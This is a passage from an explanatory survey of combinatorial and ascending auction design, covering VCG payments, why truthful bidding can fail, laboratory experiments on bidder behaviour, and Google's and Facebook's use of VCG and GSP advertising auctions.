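When demand matches supply in the auction without bidder 1, the auctioneer freezes that auction's unit price at 1. It then adjusts the fixed amounts so that the bundles bidders 2 and 3 wanted at that point remain among their favorites. By the end, bidder 2's price for three units is 5 more than its price for one, because bidder 2 gave up its third unit at a price of 2 and its second at 3. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would get those two units, so bidder 1 pays 5. Bidders 2 and 3 each pay 4, the price at which bidder 1 gave up its third unit.

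Lahaie and Lubin tested the method on a simulated auction of Bank of England loans against strong or weak collateral. The simulation was based on published summary statistics and had eight bidders and 5,000 units of £1 million each. With rising prices, the new auction took no more rounds than one that finds only equilibrium prices for the full auction. Running a separate auction for each missing bidder required about five times as many requests to bidders. With falling prices, the new auction typically took 20 rounds instead of 18, though in one case it took 15 instead of 1.

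The test used one set of values, assumed that bidders answered honestly, and involved loans that the seller could supply in any mix. It does not show how the method would perform when bidders want bundles of different items. If bidders may have any values, the method has to start with a separate price for each bidder on every bundle, so its prices are no simpler than Mishra and Parkes's.

### Why honesty is no longer a dominant strategy

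In these auctions, honest answers are only an ex post equilibrium, so each bidder does best by answering honestly if the others do. Mishra and Parkes's proof needs two activity rules. A bidder that has named a bundle must keep naming it in later rounds and must also name every other bundle that contains it. Any series of answers that obeys these rules is consistent with some value function. If the other bidders are honest, the auction ends with the VCG outcome for that value function. Choosing a series of answers is then equivalent to choosing a sealed bid in a VCG auction, where honest bidding is best.

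As in Lavi and Swamy's second-price example, the argument fails if a rival's answers depend on what other bidders have done. Suppose everyone can see the bids, and bidder 1 wants either A, which it values at 10, or B, which it values at 9. Its rival opens by asking for both items. If bidder 1 opens by asking for A, the rival plans to insist on the pair until its price reaches 30. If bidder 1 opens by asking for B, the rival plans to bid as though A were worth 30 and the pair 31. If bidder 1 is honest, it asks for A and wins nothing. If it pretends to want only B, it wins B for 31 − 30 = 1 and gains 8. The rival's plan is strange, but both activity rules allow it.

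Parkes and Ungar would make such plans harder by telling each bidder only its own prices and the bundle it is currently winning.

Another problem is that, once the allocation is settled, a bidder's answers may no longer affect what it pays. In the nine-round example, bidder 2 is sure of winning B after round 7. Its price then rises from 2 to 4, but its discount rises by the same amount, so it pays 2 whatever it does. Its answers affect only bidder 1, who pays nothing if bidder 2 keeps bidding honestly but pays 2 if bidder 2 claims that B is worth only 2. Lamy (2009), in *Ascending auctions*, objects that a bidder who would rather keep its values private has no good reason to keep answering truthfully. The final bids in a combinatorial clock auction can have the same weakness.

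The auctioneer can try to hide that the allocation is settled. Mishra and Parkes suggest leaving the full group of bidders until last. Parkes's first design added dummy bidders to compete with the winners and keep them bidding. The problem did not arise in Lahaie and Lubin's tests of ascending auctions, because every auction with one bidder removed had reached equilibrium by the time the full auction did.

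### Why winners cannot simply pay the final prices

In the nine-round example, the VCG payments are 0 for A and 2 for B. They could not be the final prices of an ascending auction, because bidder 3 keeps asking for the pair until its price reaches 4. At that point, the seller would rather sell the pair for 4 than the items separately for a total of 2.

De Vries, Schummer and Vohra proved a general version of this result, which Mishra and Parkes restate. Suppose there are two items and at least three bidders, and the items are not substitutes for one of the bidders. Then, even if the items are substitutes for all the others, there are values for which no ascending auction in which winners pay their final prices can end with the VCG payments. The proof constructs a set of cases in which the VCG payments vary but the final prices do not.

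Gul and Stacchetti proved in 2000 that an ascending auction without discounts can fail to reach Vickrey payments if every bidder must face the same prices and a bundle must cost the sum of its items' prices, even when the items are substitutes for everyone. For example, two winners can owe 8 and 1 for identical items, and no common price gives both payments. Mishra and Parkes show that even with discounts and substitutes, an auction with one rising set of prices must be able to set different prices for different bidders and to price a bundle differently from the sum of its items' prices. Ausubel's auction for substitutes uses simple item prices, but it needs several sets of them, and bidders have little reason to answer carefully when a set affects only somebody else's payment.

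Lamy proves that an ascending auction without discounts can miss the VCG payments even when the VCG outcome is certain to be in the core. In early rounds, the auction may make the wrong bidders compete and push a price too high, and it cannot lower the price later. He also proves that, if bidders may have any values, an auction that always reaches the VCG payments must sometimes raise the price for a bidder who is already winning, even if it uses discounts.

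Lamy's alternative raises prices only for losing bidders and then uses discounts to reach a core outcome. No other core outcome is better for every bidder. Under this design, winners do not have to provide information that affects only other people's payments. But like other core-selecting rules, it gives bidders a reason to shade their bids when the VCG outcome is outside the core.

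## How bidders behave under these payments

Researchers can run laboratory auctions to test whether people bid honestly. The experimenter tells each participant what every item or bundle is worth to them, and pays winners that value minus the price. Unlike a real seller, the experimenter therefore knows what an honest bid would be.

Many people fail to bid honestly even for a single item. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes an experiment in which each participant played one auction format 30 times. In ascending auctions, participants quickly learned to drop out when the price reached their value, and the price stopped at the second-highest value in 76% of auctions. In sealed second-price auctions, bidding one's value is also the best strategy, but participants kept making large mistakes. The usual mistake in such experiments is to bid above one's value.

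### Experiments with bundles

Isaac and James (2000), in *Robustness of the Incentive Compatible Combinatorial Auction*, tested VCG payments with two items, which form three possible bundles. They found high efficiency even when participants misreported their values. The misreporting was small on average, with bids rising by about 0.95 for each additional unit of value.

Chen and Takeuchi (2008), in *Multi-Object Auctions with Package Bidding*, ran a larger test with 180 students. Half bid in a sealed VCG auction and half in iBundle Extend and Adjust, the ascending auction with discounts. Three bidders competed for four items, which can form 15 bundles. One pair of items was worth slightly more together than apart, so if each item was worth 5 alone, the pair was worth about 10.8. Most participants bid against two computer programs, some of which bid honestly while others bid random amounts.

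In the sealed auction, participants bid 91.9% of their values on average. Chen and Takeuchi classified 73% of participants as underbidders, 20% as overbidders and 6.7% as truthful. Participants also did not bid on about a quarter of the bundles, although bidding on all of them was optimal.

When the rivals were honest programs, efficiency was still 93% to 95%, on a scale where 100% is the best allocation and 0% is the average of all possible ones. It fell to 79.5% when all three bidders were people, and the seller's revenue fell from about 20 to 16.4. Chen and Takeuchi remark that the human bidders behaved as if they were colluding. The honest programs bid their full value for every bundle, while people skipped some bundles and bid too little for others. Because losing bids set the winners' payments, these missing and low bids may be a simpler explanation for the drop in revenue than collusion.

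Moderate underbidding often leaves the winners unchanged. If everyone in the auction of A, B and C bid 90% of their value, bidders 1 and 2 would still win, with bids totaling 18 against 15.3. They would pay 9.9 and 2.7 instead of 11 and 3. Underbidding can change the winners when some bidders shade their bids much more than others. If bidder 1 alone cut its bid by a quarter, from 14 to 10.5, the wrong bidders would win.

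The ascending auction gave bidders more profit and the seller less revenue than the sealed auction did. The 2008 draft found no significant difference in efficiency after adjusting for the ascending auction's larger price steps, but the journal version, Chen and Takeuchi (2010), reports that the ascending auction was significantly more efficient. Groups of people needed two and a half hours for a session of three to five ascending auctions, while a session of ten sealed auctions took about an hour.

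*Auctions with Package Bidding* (Kazumori, 2005) reports experiments with professional traders as well as students, in which an auction with rising prices followed by proxy bidding outperformed VCG. *Scheduling with package auctions* (Takeuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2010) uses experiments to study how scientists might share research facilities. VCG and an ascending auction were both more efficient than a method based on submitted rankings, but the ranking method divided the resources more equally.

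### When bidders exaggerate

In *Auctions For Complements*, Marszalec (2016) found overbidding. Two "local" bidders each wanted one item, worth up to 100, and a "global" bidder wanted only the pair, worth up to 200. Students at Oxford played ten paid rounds under each payment rule, with new partners every round and no communication. The table shows the averages for 140 auctions under each rule. The core-selecting rule is close to the one that picks the core payments nearest to VCG.

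| Payment rule | Revenue | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 67.6 | 88.9% |
| Pay-as-bid | 91.5 | 97.5% |
| Core-selecting | 68.2 | 97.7% |

Theory predicted that VCG would come first on both measures, but local bidders bid above their value 59% of the time under VCG, and a fifth of their bids exceeded their value by at least 75. When Marszalec banned bids above value in separate sessions, bids fell sharply under VCG but hardly changed under the other rules.

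He interprets the high bids as the local bidders' attempts to collude by exaggerating together. Both bid the maximum of 200 in only five of the 140 auctions, and in those they earned about twice the usual joint profit. Most attempts were badly coordinated, and local bidders would have done better by bidding honestly against the bids their rivals actually made.

Two features of the experiment may also have encouraged high bids. VCG came first in every session, when participants had the least experience, and a participant whose total for a payment rule was negative received zero for that rule, which limited the losses from bidding too high. Because this protection applied to every rule, it does not by itself explain why bidders exaggerated most under VCG.

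The journal version, *Fear not the simplicity* (2018), again places VCG last. But *The Performance of Core-Selecting Auctions* (Heczko, Kittsteiner and Ott, 2018) found that VCG and core-selecting rules produced efficient allocations about equally often, and that the core-selecting rules raised more revenue. The two experiments cast more doubt on VCG's revenue than on its efficiency.

### From stamps to online advertising

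Rothkopf wrote in 2007 that, as far as he knew, nobody had used a general VCG process in real commerce, leaving aside simple second-price auctions, which stamp sellers had run by mail long before Vickrey's paper. Later exceptions include the FCC's assignment stage of 2016–17 and, on a much larger scale, online advertising. *Online ad auctions* (McLaughlin and Friedman, 2016) reports that Facebook adopted VCG in 2010.

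Search engines mostly used a different rule, the generalized second-price (GSP) auction. Advertisers bid per click, the highest bidder gets the most prominent slot, and each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. Unlike the single-item second-price auction, GSP does not make honest bidding optimal. Suppose three slots bring 400, 280 and 196 clicks, and four advertisers value a click at 40, 30, 20 and 10. If all bid honestly, the first advertiser pays 30 a click and gains 400 × (40 − 30) = 4,000. If it instead bid just under 30, it would drop to the second slot, pay 20 a click and gain 280 × (40 − 20) = 5,600.

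Under VCG, the first advertiser pays for the clicks that each rival loses by moving down a slot:

120 × 30 + 84 × 20 + 196 × 10 = 7,240.

Its gain is 16,000 − 7,240 = 8,760, compared with 7,560 in the second slot, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

McLaughlin and Friedman used these numbers in an experiment funded by Google. Four people competed for three slots and could change their bids at any time during three minutes, while a display showed their earnings. VCG was about 3% more efficient than GSP with these values and 10% to 20% more efficient when competition was closer, and revenue was similar under both rules. Earlier experiments had found no clear difference between the rules, and one found considerable overbidding under both. The continuous display probably helped, because participants could find a good bid by trial and error without understanding the payment formula.

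In the summer of 2002, a few months after introducing GSP, Google considered replacing it with VCG. Varian and Harris say the company decided against the change because its engineers were busy with the fast-growing GSP system, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids.

The example shows why the last reason mattered. In the GSP equilibrium with the lowest revenue, the second, third and fourth advertisers bid 18.10, 13 and 10, and the seller collects 12,840. Honest bids under VCG produce the same revenue. But if the seller switched to VCG and advertisers kept their old bids, it would collect 10,236, or 20% less.

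In 2012, Google adopted a version of VCG for contextual advertisements, which it matches to the text of a web page. By then, it had to decide how many advertisements to show and at what size, as well as their order, because one highly relevant advertisement in a larger size could attract more clicks than four ordinary ones. Deciding when to show a single larger advertisement and what to charge for it was hard under GSP but easy under VCG.

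Honest bids were also easier to reuse. An advertiser could bid its value per click without knowing whether the page would show a horizontal or vertical list. It could use the same bid in outside exchanges that ran second-price auctions. An advertiser whose keyword matched many different searches could bid its average value.

VCG payments depend on how many clicks each slot attracts, but Google did not need to forecast the clicks. It could charge the first advertiser 30 for each click on its own slot and credit it 10 for each click on either slot below. In the example, the advertiser pays a total of 12,000 − 2,800 − 1,960 = 7,240, as before.

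Varian and Harris write that the system still took considerable work because of "edge cases", and they describe the result as reasonably close to a pure Vickrey auction. They add that VCG gives advertisers a reason to be honest but doesn't necessarily give one to the publishers who own the pages.

These accounts describe auctions from 2010 to 2016, and advertising companies sometimes change their rules. In October 2021, for example, Google announced that AdSense, its service for placing ads on other companies' pages, would move to first-price auctions.

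### Misunderstanding the rule

The best evidence that bidders misunderstand VCG comes from the sessions against computer programs. The participants knew their values, faced no budget limit and had nobody to collude with, yet most still underbid. After losing an auction, they raised their bids by an average of 13% of value, and after winning one they lowered them by 6%. Lowering a bid after winning makes sense if winners pay what they bid, but not under VCG.

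The way an auction is presented also affects how people bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), which tests AI agents in sealed and ascending auctions, cites earlier studies in which ascending formats improved people's bidding. One of these, by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, found that people also bid more honestly in a sealed second-price auction when the experimenters' description made clear how it resembled an ascending auction.

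Explaining the payments to people may not be enough to make them bid their true values. Marszalec's participants had to pass a test on each rule before playing, and few failed, but many then bid far above their values. Some of Chen and Takeuchi's participants learned that a truthful program would bid its true value on every bundle. They became 16 percentage points more likely to bid on any given bundle, but the amounts they bid hardly changed.

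The auctioneer can also describe the auction to each bidder as a menu of bundles at prices the bidder cannot change, from which the auctioneer picks the best bundle for the bidder according to the bidder's own bids. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) notes that every rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy has such a description, though it may be cumbersome.

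*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) tested menu descriptions in a matching problem, where participants rank options instead of bidding money. Many people learned to calculate the outcome without realizing that honesty was best. A short menu description conveyed that last point better, but its average effect on behavior was small.

Some untruthful bids may also come from indifference rather than confusion. A bidder who reports 92% of its value usually wins the same bundle at the same price, so it has little to gain from working out the best strategy.

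### Distrusting the auctioneer

Bidders may also bid below their values because they fear that the seller will insert fake bids. This fear has some basis, as Rothkopf cites a documented case from Lucking-Reiley's history of Vickrey auctions in which a seller cheated.

The experiments provide little evidence about how often distrust causes underbidding. In Chen and Takeuchi's and Marszalec's experiments, a computer applied the payment rule and no seller had money at stake. Distrust is therefore unlikely to have caused the underbidding there, and it cannot explain overbidding. An experimenter could measure the effect of distrust by comparing auctions in which the seller can insert bids with auctions in which it cannot.

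### Facing a different problem

Some bidders understand the rule and trust the seller, but honesty is not their best strategy because an assumption of the proof fails. Marszalec's local bidders may be an example, if they were trying to collude. But because most of them failed to coordinate, it is hard to tell whether their bids reflect attempted collusion, mistakes or a desire to win.

Outside the laboratory, bidders have clearer reasons not to bid their true values. Budgets and return targets change what advertisers' autobidders should bid, and companies in spectrum clock auctions can submit bids that affect only their rivals' payments. But the seller doesn't know the true values, so it can rarely infer the reason from the bids alone. For example, the $65 million bid from Rothkopf's budget-limited client could also have come from a company that misunderstood the auction or feared a fake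 bid.
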